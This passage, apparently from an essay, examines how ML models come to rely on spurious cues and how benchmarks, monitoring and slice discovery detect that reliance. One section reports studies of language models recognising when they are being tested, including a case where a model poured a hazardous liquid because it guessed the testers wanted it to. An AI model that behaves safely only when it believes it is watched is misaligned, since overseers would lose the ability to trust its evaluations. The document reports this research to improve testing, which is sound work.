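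Real networks mostly followed this pattern. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial cues, then removed the networks' reliance on four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on pictures where only the other cues were wrong. The effect was much smaller in bird photographs, with a network already trained on ImageNet. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only a watermark was wrong. The treatment was still well worth using, because it raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%.

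The eight-cue experiment also shows that a model can pass a test for a listed cue while still using that cue. Changing one cue rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five runs. Measuring how far each change moved the network's confidence revealed all eight. A tester who erases the marker should therefore check the model's confidence as well as its answer. Alavi also offers a certificate that puts an upper limit on a model's error rate under a tested set of changes, and says that it doesn't cover cues outside that set.

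### When the cue is the test itself

Some language models can detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves safely only when its situation looks like a test, it will pass every test it recognises, however many dangers the tests cover. Testers have known about this cue for some time, so it counts as listed, but it is hard to vary because that requires a test that doesn't look like one.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, asking nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes was still below a simple human baseline. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, and the AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial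 families, though even those models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, now have successors.

The measurement itself contained a spurious cue. All six models in one comparison rated transcripts written by a Claude model as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in their scores. The researchers were able to correct for this only because they had noticed it.

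A model that recognises a test when asked may not have noticed it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering. In a set of simulated cybersecurity tasks, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked.

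A model's failure to mention a test isn't good evidence that it didn't recognize one, either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern of activity inside six openly available models that distinguished test questions from ordinary chats, with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, though the pattern may partly reflect differences in format. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions contained no sign that it thought it was being tested.

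It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it didn't. In another case, though, a model reasoned that it might be in a test and that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, so it poured the liquid despite the hazard. Heidari and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. In one experiment, making models reason about being in a test had little effect on their benchmark results. In others, such reasoning made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions.

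In both the simulated tasks and the replays of the AISI incident, Anthropic's newer models behaved better but also recognised the tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

One partial check is to compare tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested, first in safety evaluations and then in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests that involved attempts to get round the model's safeguards. This suggests that most of the evaluations weren't obviously artificial, though the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

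### How a reliabilist can reply

A reliabilist can accept all this and point out that an unlisted cue matters only if it stops working in use. If technicians everywhere keep placing markers the same way, model B's patients will get correct diagnoses at the usual rate. If a cue does vary in use, its effects will show up in a random sample of cases from use. Suppose a tester draws 300 films at random from every hospital where the model will be used and finds no errors. The 1% limit then covers the marker, the patient's posture and every other cue, listed or not.

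This is the reliabilist's best answer, because it provides some assurance without any guess about cues, but that assurance is only about the average. A low overall failure rate doesn't show that the model works for a small group, such as patients with a particular implant. If 1% of patients have the implant, a model could be wrong about every one of them and still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in the sample.

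The sample also has to come from the past. Hospitals change, and using a model can itself change them. Watson imagines moving the pneumonia model discussed by Caruana and colleagues to a hospital where doctors rely on it alone to decide whom to treat first. Because the model rates asthma patients as low risk, they might no longer get the extra care that had kept their risk low, and its predictions about them would then be wrong.

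The natural response is to keep testing. Each hospital can check the model on its own films before using it, then check a fresh sample every month. This would catch the problem with model B at hospital 2 almost at once, even if nobody there had noticed the markers. It also helps with models that recognise tests, because the films come from real use and don't have to imitate it.

How well monitoring works depends on how often the cue fails and how many cases people check. Suppose the fourth hospital uses model B. The marker there has always matched the diagnosis, but the technicians become careless. If they misplace the marker on 5% of films, a sample of 60 films has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If they misplace it on 0.5%, the hospital needs about 600 films for the same chance. Someone also has to find the right diagnosis for each film without relying on the model, which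 may take weeks or require another scan.

With monitoring, a hospital therefore doesn't have to guess which cues a model uses, but it does have to decide how many errors it can tolerate before it detects a problem. Relying on monitoring is reasonable for a model that sorts routine films for a doctor to review, but not where a single error could be disastrous, as with a system that can act on its own and do serious damage before anyone checks.

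Another approach is to list more cues. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, propose that everyone with a stake in a system should be able to contribute a test, which could include activists, journalists and expert witnesses as well as the developers. Some could keep their tests private so that developers can't train the system to pass them. The researchers argue that the more varied tests a system passes, the harder it is for the system to be right for the wrong reason.

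Using more testers helps more when they think differently from one another. If each of ten testers independently has a 20% chance of thinking of a given cue, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But suppose each tester has a 40% chance of thinking of any cue in the more obvious half, while the other half would never occur to anyone with their training. Each tester still thinks of 20% of the cues on average, but the ten together miss just over 50%, and adding another hundred testers with the same training would hardly change this.

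All thirteen members of the commission that examined Clever Hans missed the head movements. Some testers use ready-made benchmarks or automated search to find cues they wouldn't think of, but when people list the cues themselves, the mix of people matters more than the number. A radiographer and an engineer who services X-ray machines will probably find more cues than ten radiographers would.

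## Do generic shift benchmarks avoid the guess?

Even a varied group of testers at a hospital can list only the cues that one of them thinks of. A tester could instead run the model on a *generic shift benchmark* and see whether the score falls. Such a benchmark is a ready-made collection of shifted data, built without the tested model's suspected cue in mind. Films from hospitals 2 and 3 would be one if a tester used them for every X-ray model, whatever each model might have learned.

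Someone can run a generic shift benchmark without guessing anything about the model, but its builders needed some reason for choosing the shifts they included.

### What the builders assume

One method is to list alterations and apply each to ordinary test data. ImageNet-C, from 2019, adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. This makes sense if such damage happens in real life and leaves the right answer unchanged, as when a photograph of a cow is slightly blurred.

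Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, did something similar with chest X-rays. They altered brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (which mainly affects the mid-tones), because these relate to how any machine takes an image. Among models with similar ordinary scores, the tests showed that newer transformer networks kept steadier error rates than older designs. But none of the five alterations removes a metal marker, so model B, the marker detector, would probably pass all but the most severe tests. Islam and colleagues say that the right choice of tests depends on the data and the task.

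For language, *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) catalogues alterations to text by the levels linguists use to describe language, from spelling and grammar to meaning and dialect. A language model wrote the altered sentences, about 100 for each alteration in each of four tasks, and people checked them. The catalogue also includes three alterations aimed at weaknesses researchers already knew about, such as trouble with names from regions that are probably rare in training data. This general-purpose catalogue therefore relies partly on earlier testers' successful guesses.

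A second method is to collect data from new places or times. WILDS, from 2021, brings together ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. One of them, described in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), contains medical images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. Hospitals stain slides and collect samples differently, so a model that relies on the visible effects of those differences may do worse on images from the fourth. The benchmark's builders don't have to say which effect a model will use, but they have to expect that it will vary between hospitals.

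The third method uses *adversarial* attacks, in which a computer searches for the small change to an input that most harms the model's performance. The builders limit the size of the change, for example by letting each pixel become only slightly lighter or darker, but they don't choose which feature it affects. They assume that a change too small to notice can't alter the right answer. Such changes can reduce a model's accuracy to zero.

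### A drop at an outside hospital

The best case for generic benchmarks comes from the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals partly by a metal token. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from one or two of these sources and tested them on the rest. Scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

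| Source of training films | AUC on held-out films from the same source | AUC on films from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

When the network trained on both sources was tested on films from Indiana, its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. Nobody needed to suspect a token, or any other cue, to detect this drop. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, which made the test less sensitive. For the two networks trained on a single source, the drop in Indiana was too small to distinguish from chance.

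To explain the fall, the researchers needed an idea of what had gone wrong. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and only 1.2% of the NIH films, so a network could do well on the combined films just by recognising where each came from. Zech and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They ranked the films by hospital alone, ignoring everything in the image. This gave an AUC of 0.861.
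- They tested the network trained on both sources on each source separately. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one source.
- They trained another network to name the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the films from NIH and Mount Sinai.
- They made heat maps of the regions this second network used. The metal token stood out, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

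A counterfactual test that erased the token would have left plenty of other signs of the hospital, and the tester might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the hospital at all.

Finally, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out films and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out films and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks were using the difference between the hospitals.

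The outside test revealed the problem without a guess, but the later experiments that identified it relied on one. The Indiana films were particularly well suited to exposing this cue because they all came from one source, so recognising the source couldn't help a network decide which of them showed pneumonia. Films from any other single source with the same pneumonia rate throughout would have worked too.

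Cues that vary within a single hospital are harder to catch. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers learned only after looking through the images by hand. Testing at an outside hospital that equipped its departments the same way might not have exposed a model that relied on this difference.

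### Can undirected experiments do better?

Scientists have long run experiments without a specific hypothesis. The historian Friedrich Steinle called this *exploratory experimentation* in the 1990s. In one of his cases, André-Marie Ampère moved a magnetic needle to many positions around an electric wire in 1820, looking for regularities before he had a theory. The philosopher Laura Franklin later described a modern version in biology, where instruments measure thousands of genes at once and researchers look for patterns afterwards. Franklin pointed out that background theory still guides such work, because it is the reason biologists think genes are worth measuring.

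Generic benchmarks resemble these experiments, and a recent simulation seems to support them. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021), in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, created groups of simulated scientists who try to learn about an unknown world, such as an alien species whose members vary in height, weight and brain size, with some of these properties linked. Each scientist chooses a value for one property, observes an alien with that value, updates a theory and shares data or theories with the others.

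The scientists differ in how they choose observations. Some look near cases their theory explains well, some look near cases it explains badly, and some look where two theories disagree. Others seek cases unlike any they have seen, or choose at random. Over 9,060 simulations, those who chose at random had the most accurate theories of the whole world. Those who looked for confirmation had the least accurate, although their theories fitted their own data best. Even those who tried to prove themselves wrong did worse than those who chose at random, because they kept returning to a narrow part of the world.

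Something similar may have happened in economics. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a blog post about the simulation, described a dispute over whether people play games as the standard theory predicts. Supporters tended to choose games in which the theory did well, and opponents chose games in which it did badly, which led to a proposal to pick the games at random. Developers who want their model to pass are similarly tempted to choose only easy tests, and a benchmark built by someone else makes that harder.

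However, the simulation leaves out much of what makes shortcuts hard to find. Its scientists already know every property they can measure, so the simulation has no equivalent of a cue that nobody has listed. Hullman makes the same point about real research, where sampling experiments at random requires some theory of which experiments are possible. Dubova agreed in reply that experiments probably can't be perfectly theory-neutral.

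The simulated scientists also can't run a counterfactual test, which would change one property and hold the others fixed. When they set one property, the others take whatever values usually go with it. This is like requesting more films with markers, most of which will show patients with pneumonia. The informative test would be to erase the marker and change nothing else. The simulation therefore doesn't compare random choice with the kind of hypothesis-driven test that works best for identifying a cue.

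The study also scores theories on a representative sample of the world, while a tester may care most about rare cases. Choosing films at random from hospital 1 is an in-distribution test, which doesn't separate A from B. Random choice helps much more when it covers many hospitals, but then somebody has already chosen to vary the hospital. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) reports that Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to abandon carefully designed experiments.

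### Ten models ranked in two ways

If generic benchmarks reliably exposed shortcuts, the models that do best on them would rely on shortcuts least. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They used ten models that answer a question by finding the answer in a passage, including five among the most downloaded of their kind. All ten had learned the task from SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short texts.

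The researchers first ranked the models by accuracy on five other question-answering datasets, all of which earlier researchers had used as out-of-distribution tests. They then ranked them by reliance on five known shortcuts:

- choosing an answer close to words from the question
- choosing the first name, place or other item of the type the question asks for
- matching rare words in the question
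- expecting the answer to contain words from the question
- expecting an answer of a particular length

To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided the held-out SQuAD questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't. They calculated how much a model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second, as a percentage.

The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well two rankings of the ten models agree. It is roughly the fraction of the 45 model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives τ between the ranking by accuracy on each dataset and the ranking by average reliance on shortcuts, with the least reliant model first.

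| Test data | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Pairs in the same order, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 87% |
| SQuAD, held-out questions | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

The paper also prints slightly higher values for the first two datasets, but its scores for the individual models give 0.81 and 0.76.

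The three best outside datasets are useful guides, but hardly better than the ordinary held-out questions. The difference between 0.81 and 0.70 comes from only two or three pairs of models, so it could easily be chance. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are clearly worse, and ranking models by accuracy on NaturalQuestions is little better than tossing a coin for each pair. Combining all five outside datasets gave 0.76, which is no better than using one well-chosen dataset.

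For someone choosing a single model, the top of the ranking matters most. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65% when a shortcut didn't work, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on shortcuts. That model tied for first on the held-out SQuAD questions. For this choice, the two out-of-distribution tests were a worse guide than the in-distribution test they were supposed to improve on.

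Štefánik and colleagues suspected that the datasets contained the same shortcuts. To check, they trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset separately and measured how much each resulting model relied on the SQuAD shortcuts. The model trained on SQuAD lost 3.17% of its accuracy when a shortcut didn't work, while the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15.28% and 16.21%. The models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied on shortcuts slightly less than the SQuAD model overall, but of the seven shortcuts they inspected, the AdversarialQA model still relied significantly on three and the NewsQA model on four. A model that learns such a shortcut from SQuAD can therefore keep using it on the supposedly new data.

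But sharing shortcuts doesn't fully explain which datasets make good tests. The network relied heavily on shortcuts when trained on TriviaQA, yet that dataset was still the best at ranking models. The researchers couldn't find a property that fully explained why some datasets work better than others. They suggest that the two worst datasets have unusual formatting, so scores on them partly measure how well a model handles that formatting.

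Štefánik and colleagues tested benchmarks against a list of shortcuts that earlier researchers had found, so their study of whether a benchmark works without guesses about cues itself depended on other people's guesses. They acknowledge that such lists cover only a small part of what can go wrong. NaturalQuestions might be good at exposing some cue that isn't on the list, and this study would not detect that.

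### Cues that the new data share

A generic shift benchmark can miss a model's reliance on a cue that the test data shares with the training data. In the X-ray example, Hospital 3 looks like a good test because it has a different machine and older patients, but B passes there because the marking habit is the same.

A benchmark with more hospitals is more likely to include one that marks films without regard to how ill the patient is. If one hospital in ten does this, a benchmark with 20 hospitals chosen at random has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of including at least one. If it includes two, B scores 50% at those two and 95% at the other 18, averaging 90.5%. A developer might be satisfied with that average unless they also checked the score at each hospital.

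The calculation assumes that the hospitals set their habits independently. If all 20 belong to one company and follow one manual, they effectively count as one hospital.

Some cues come from medical practice that is much the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a tube, which is easier to see than the condition. A model that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals but would fail on a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. They say such models "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

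Adding more hospitals wouldn't help much here, since they all treat the condition. A tester needs films from before treatment, and someone has to realise that the stage of treatment matters before asking for them. They can realise this from knowing that doctors will use the model to decide whom to treat, even if they haven't thought of tubes.

### When accuracy rises everywhere

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to help models cope with new sources of data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, each with data from several sources. Ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as the best of them. Held-out and shifted accuracy also tend to rise together, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*.

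Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would make spurious cues harmful, although researchers use them to test for this. If they are right, results on these benchmarks don't show that shortcuts are rarely a problem or that developers should simply aim for higher accuracy.

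The X-ray example shows how this can happen. A model that combined evidence from the lungs and the marker could beat both A and B at hospital 1. It could also beat them at hospital 3, where the marker is just as informative, but it would lose to A at hospital 2. Researchers who compared many models using hospital 3 would find that accuracy at hospital 1 predicts accuracy at hospital 3, and might decide that the marker does no harm. If they used hospital 2 instead, they could find that models with higher accuracy at hospital 1 have lower accuracy at hospital 2.

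A set of coloured handwritten digits gives a more extreme case. In two of its three groups of pictures, colour predicts the right answer 90% and 80% of the time. In the third, the relationship is reversed, and colour is right only 10% of the time. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the first two groups and badly on the third. Adding a fourth group helped only when it included the reversed relationship. When colour was right 70% of the time in the added group, the worst result remained far from the typical one. When the added group was reversed, the gap became much smaller, presumably because the methods could now learn from one reversed group before being tested on the other.

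*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a benchmark to reliably test whether a model has learned the causes of the answer. For features that merely correlate with the answer, either the correlation must reverse in the new data or the features must become much noisier. Benchmarks that include such reversals don't show a strong positive link between held-out accuracy and accuracy under the shift.

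Testers can therefore check a benchmark without naming a cue, by running many models on it and seeing whether accuracy on the line appears. If it does, the benchmark is probably poor at exposing harmful shortcuts. But testers can't tell from this check whether the benchmark leaves out a harmful shift or whether no such shift will ever occur in the task. In the second case, a reliabilist could reasonably call the benchmark realistic.

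Some evidence suggests that the harmful shifts do occur. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues report cases in which models with better held-out accuracy do worse on real shifted data, though earlier comparisons had almost never found this. Salaudeen and colleagues, whose search for hidden subsets in chest X-rays was described earlier, found the same inverse pattern within several widely used benchmarks, sometimes in more than half of the shifted data. So a benchmark may contain the right shift while its average score hides it, as with the 20 hospitals.

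### Robust to attacks, reliant on backgrounds

Adversarial attacks seem to require the least guessing, because a computer looks for the weakness. Developers also use them in *adversarial training*, where a model learns from attacked images so that it will resist later attacks. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that this training often makes a model rely more on spurious cues, though one might expect the opposite.

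Part of the reason is that an attacker can make only limited changes to an input. The attacker can concentrate those changes on the legitimate features if the model uses only those, but has to spread them more thinly if the model also uses spurious cues. Using more cues can therefore make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple mathematical model.

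When the limit applies to each pixel separately, an attacker can change every pixel as easily as one, so whether a feature can be hidden depends on how much it changes the brightness of each pixel. Suppose pneumonia makes part of a lung 5 brightness levels lighter on a scale of 256, while a metal marker is 150 levels lighter than its surroundings. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 8 levels can hide the pneumonia but not the marker. Model A could then fail on every film with pneumonia, while B would still be right 95% of the time. A hospital that chose between them by resistance to these attacks would choose B.

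The researchers tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds typical of their own class and onto random backgrounds, then compared accuracy. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one trained against strong attacks. Nine of the ten models trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to the image relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did, compared with five of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel.

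Moayeri and colleagues also compared two generic benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise to photographs, the adversarially trained models did about as well as their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. They did worse than predicted on ObjectNet, which contains household objects photographed at home from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Blur and noise degrade the object and the background alike, so a cow still appears with grass, whereas ObjectNet breaks the usual link between objects and their surroundings. A developer who tested the models only on ImageNet-C would not have seen that adversarial training had made them more dependent on backgrounds.

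ObjectNet is a fair example of a generic benchmark that worked, but it did so because its builders chose to vary backgrounds, angles and rotations. They needed to know what usually accompanies an object in a photograph, even though they didn't need to know about the 20 models.

### When developers know the shift

Even a benchmark that breaks the link a model relies on can become uninformative once everyone knows how it does so. VQA-CP is a set of questions about pictures. Models often ignore the picture and give the most common answer to that type of question, so VQA-CP makes the common answers for each type different in the training and test data. It began as a test of this one known shortcut and later became the standard out-of-distribution benchmark for the task.

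Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most published methods for VQA-CP relied on knowledge of how the benchmark was built. For instance, if "yes" was the common answer in training, a method could favour "no" in the test. If 80% of the training answers to some type of question are "yes" and 80% of the test answers are "no", a program that always answers "no" scores 80% without looking at the pictures. They also showed that very simple methods, including one that generates answers at random, beat the best published results on some types of question.

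Many researchers had also used the test data to choose between versions of their methods, which makes a score even less informative about any other shift. Benchmark builders can avoid this by keeping the test data private or regularly replacing them with data from new sources. But a high score on a famous public benchmark may show only that a method suits that benchmark's shift.

### What takes the place of the guess

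A tester can use a generic benchmark without guessing which cue the model uses. The tester still has to assume that the cue stops predicting the right answer somewhere in the benchmark, and that the effect is large enough to change a score somebody looks at.

This assumption is often easier to defend than a specific guess. An engineer may have no idea what an X-ray model has learned but know that hospitals buy different machines, train their technicians separately and treat different patients. The engineer can therefore expect many accidental links between a film and a diagnosis to differ between hospitals, though with less confidence where hospitals share a manual. There is no similar reason to expect a break in links that come from standard treatment, such as the one between a chest tube and the diagnosis, and blurring the films would not break either kind of link.

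The knowledge needed here is about hospitals, and people can get it without explaining the model. Generic benchmarks therefore fit the weak version of the reliabilist's reply, which lets experts guide the testing. They also give the strong version some support, because a tester who knows nothing about the cues can still discover a failure, as happened with the films from Indiana. But when a model passes, the tester has to ask what the benchmark's builders varied, and whether a cue like the metal marker could have stayed the same throughout.

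## Can automated search find a cue nobody suspected?

A hospital that has run out of ideas about what an X-ray model might have learned could use software to search. Some programs look for groups of films that the model gets wrong, and others make new films to see which changes affect its answers. Nobody has to specify the metal marker in advance. But each program starts from an input, such as a list of attributes or a collection of known errors, that limits what it can find.

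### Averaging over the worst cases

The simplest search ignores what the films look like. A tester picks a share α of the cases, takes the ones where the model did worst, and calculates the error rate among them. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model makes 50 errors on the 1,000 films from hospital 1. The worst 100 films include all 50 errors, so the error rate among them is 50%. No group that contains at least a tenth of the films can have a higher error rate, even if nobody has thought of that group.

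For a given α, the worst-case error rate depends only on the model's overall accuracy, so it can't show whether the model relies on a particular cue. If a fraction e of all answers is wrong, the worst-case error rate is e/α, up to a maximum of 100%. Model A, which reads lungs, and model B, which detects the marker, both make 50 errors, so both have a worst-case error rate of 50%. The films A gets wrong may have nothing else in common. To tell the models apart, a search has to be limited to groups of films that share some property.

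Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, have the tester choose a set of attributes, Z, such as the patient's age and sex. They write μ(Z) for the model's average loss among cases with the same attributes, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. The worst-case performance is then

W_α = max E_Q[μ(Z)],

where the maximum is over every subgroup Q that can be defined by Z and makes up at least a share α of the data. In practice, they train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z. They then average the worst predictions on separate data and correct for the second model's mistakes.

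The choice of Z makes a large difference at hospital 1. In the table, α = 0.1 and A's errors are assumed to be spread evenly.

| What Z contains | Worst-case error rate, model A | Worst-case error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every detail of the film, and the diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Presence of the marker | 5% | 5% |
| Presence of the marker, and the diagnosis | 5% | 50% |

B is wrong about 5% of both the marked and the unmarked films (25 of 500 in each group), so grouping the films by marker alone doesn't reveal the problem. B's errors stand out only when Z also includes the diagnosis. The tester doesn't have to know that this combination matters, but somebody must have recorded both attributes.

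Searching all combinations of recorded attributes can still be very useful. Li and colleagues studied models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. When Z included everything recorded about a patient, the average loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the overall average.

They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. All four were 59–61% accurate on images taken up to 2013. One had the best average loss, but another did best in the worst subgroups defined by the images' location, weather and other metadata. That model was based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was 56% accurate, compared with 51–53% for the others. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31–33%. Comparing the models on the worst subgroups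 had therefore identified the one that did best on the later images, without using any of those images.

This worked because the weaknesses already showed up in the older images. But at the fourth hospital, the marker always matches the diagnosis, so B makes no errors and its worst-case error rate is 0 for any choice of Z. If A misclassifies 5% of the films there, its unrestricted worst-case rate is 50%, and a tester who trusted this measure would choose B.

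### Clustering the errors

A *slice* is a subset of the data with a shared property on which a model may do unusually badly, such as X-rays of pneumonia without a marker. *Slice discovery* programs look for slices when nobody has recorded the relevant attributes. A well-known example is the program that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that inputs with similar content get similar numbers.
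2. **Cluster.** A statistical procedure groups inputs that have similar embeddings, the same right answer and the same answer from the model. One cluster might consist mostly of false alarms.
3. **Describe.** The program compares each cluster with thousands of phrases, which the network has also turned into numbers, and picks the closest phrase.

The tests of Domino used 1,235 problems made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each problem contained a known slice, meaning a subset of the data, on which a model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of the problems, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's first choice of phrase to describe the slice was its name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

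In some of the problems, the weakness came from a correlation between the right answer and another feature, as with the marker. On problems of this type that used photographs, a much simpler method, sorting the cases by the right answer and the model's answer, did better than Domino's clustering. For model B, this would produce one pile of 25 missed pneumonias, all without markers, and another of 25 false alarms, all with markers. A radiographer who looked through both piles might well notice the difference.

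The planted correlations had strengths between 0.2 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correlation between marker and diagnosis at hospital 1 is stronger, at 0.9. As this correlation approaches 1, B makes fewer errors, which leaves fewer to sort or cluster.

Slice discovery also depends on the embedding placing the right examples close together. For medical images, Eyuboglu and colleagues used networks trained on scans paired with text. If the text never mentions a technician's marker, such a network is unlikely to learn to represent it, and marked and unmarked films may end up in the same cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could create a false sense of security about slices they fail to find.

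### Can people tell what a slice has in common?

After a search finds a cluster of errors, someone must still work out what they share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They showed slices to 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each slice contained 20 photographs of the same kind of object, such as a train or a giraffe, which a model had often failed to detect. The students had to describe a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

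The researchers then checked the descriptions on new samples of matching images, and could find enough images to check 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

| How the program chose the 20 photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
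| At random from the model's errors | 35% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's wasn't. The 35% means people can sometimes find a real weakness just by looking through a model's mistakes.

Slices that seemed to have an obvious theme were no more trustworthy than the others. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the programs look for errors, so they may pick out the few failures from a group that the model usually handles well. A slice full of giraffes behind fences might only mean that the program chose the ones the model missed.

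Three students described each slice. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, and all different for 30%. Slice discovery therefore helps people form hypotheses, but they still have to test those hypotheses on new data, as they would their own.

### Removing a cue without naming it

Developers might not need a description if a program could find what the errors have in common and make the model stop using it. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) tried this in *ShortcutProbe*. For each answer, such as "waterbird", they collected pictures for which the model gave that answer correctly and pictures for which it gave that answer incorrectly. The second group contains no waterbirds, so whatever leads the model to the same answer in both groups may be a spurious cue. The method looks for this shared information in the numbers the network computes just before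 it answers, then retrains the network's last step so that this information no longer supports the answer.

On a large collection of chest X-rays, the method raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 22.0% to 75.0%, although average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. It didn't need labels for the patients' race or sex, which defined the groups. A simpler method that retrained the same last step on the same data, also without group labels, reached 72.7% in the worst-affected group. In another experiment, the method still helped somewhat when the researchers replaced the shared information it had found with random directions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from retraining on new data rather than from finding the cue.

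Zheng and colleagues also found that the method depends on informative mistakes. When they used the training data for bird pictures, it brought almost no improvement, because the model already got most of those pictures right. Data the model hadn't seen worked much better.

The method produces a set of numbers but doesn't identify a cue. A developer can see that accuracy has improved for the groups in the test, but can't easily tell whether the model has stopped using the marker or stopped using something else.

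### Making new inputs

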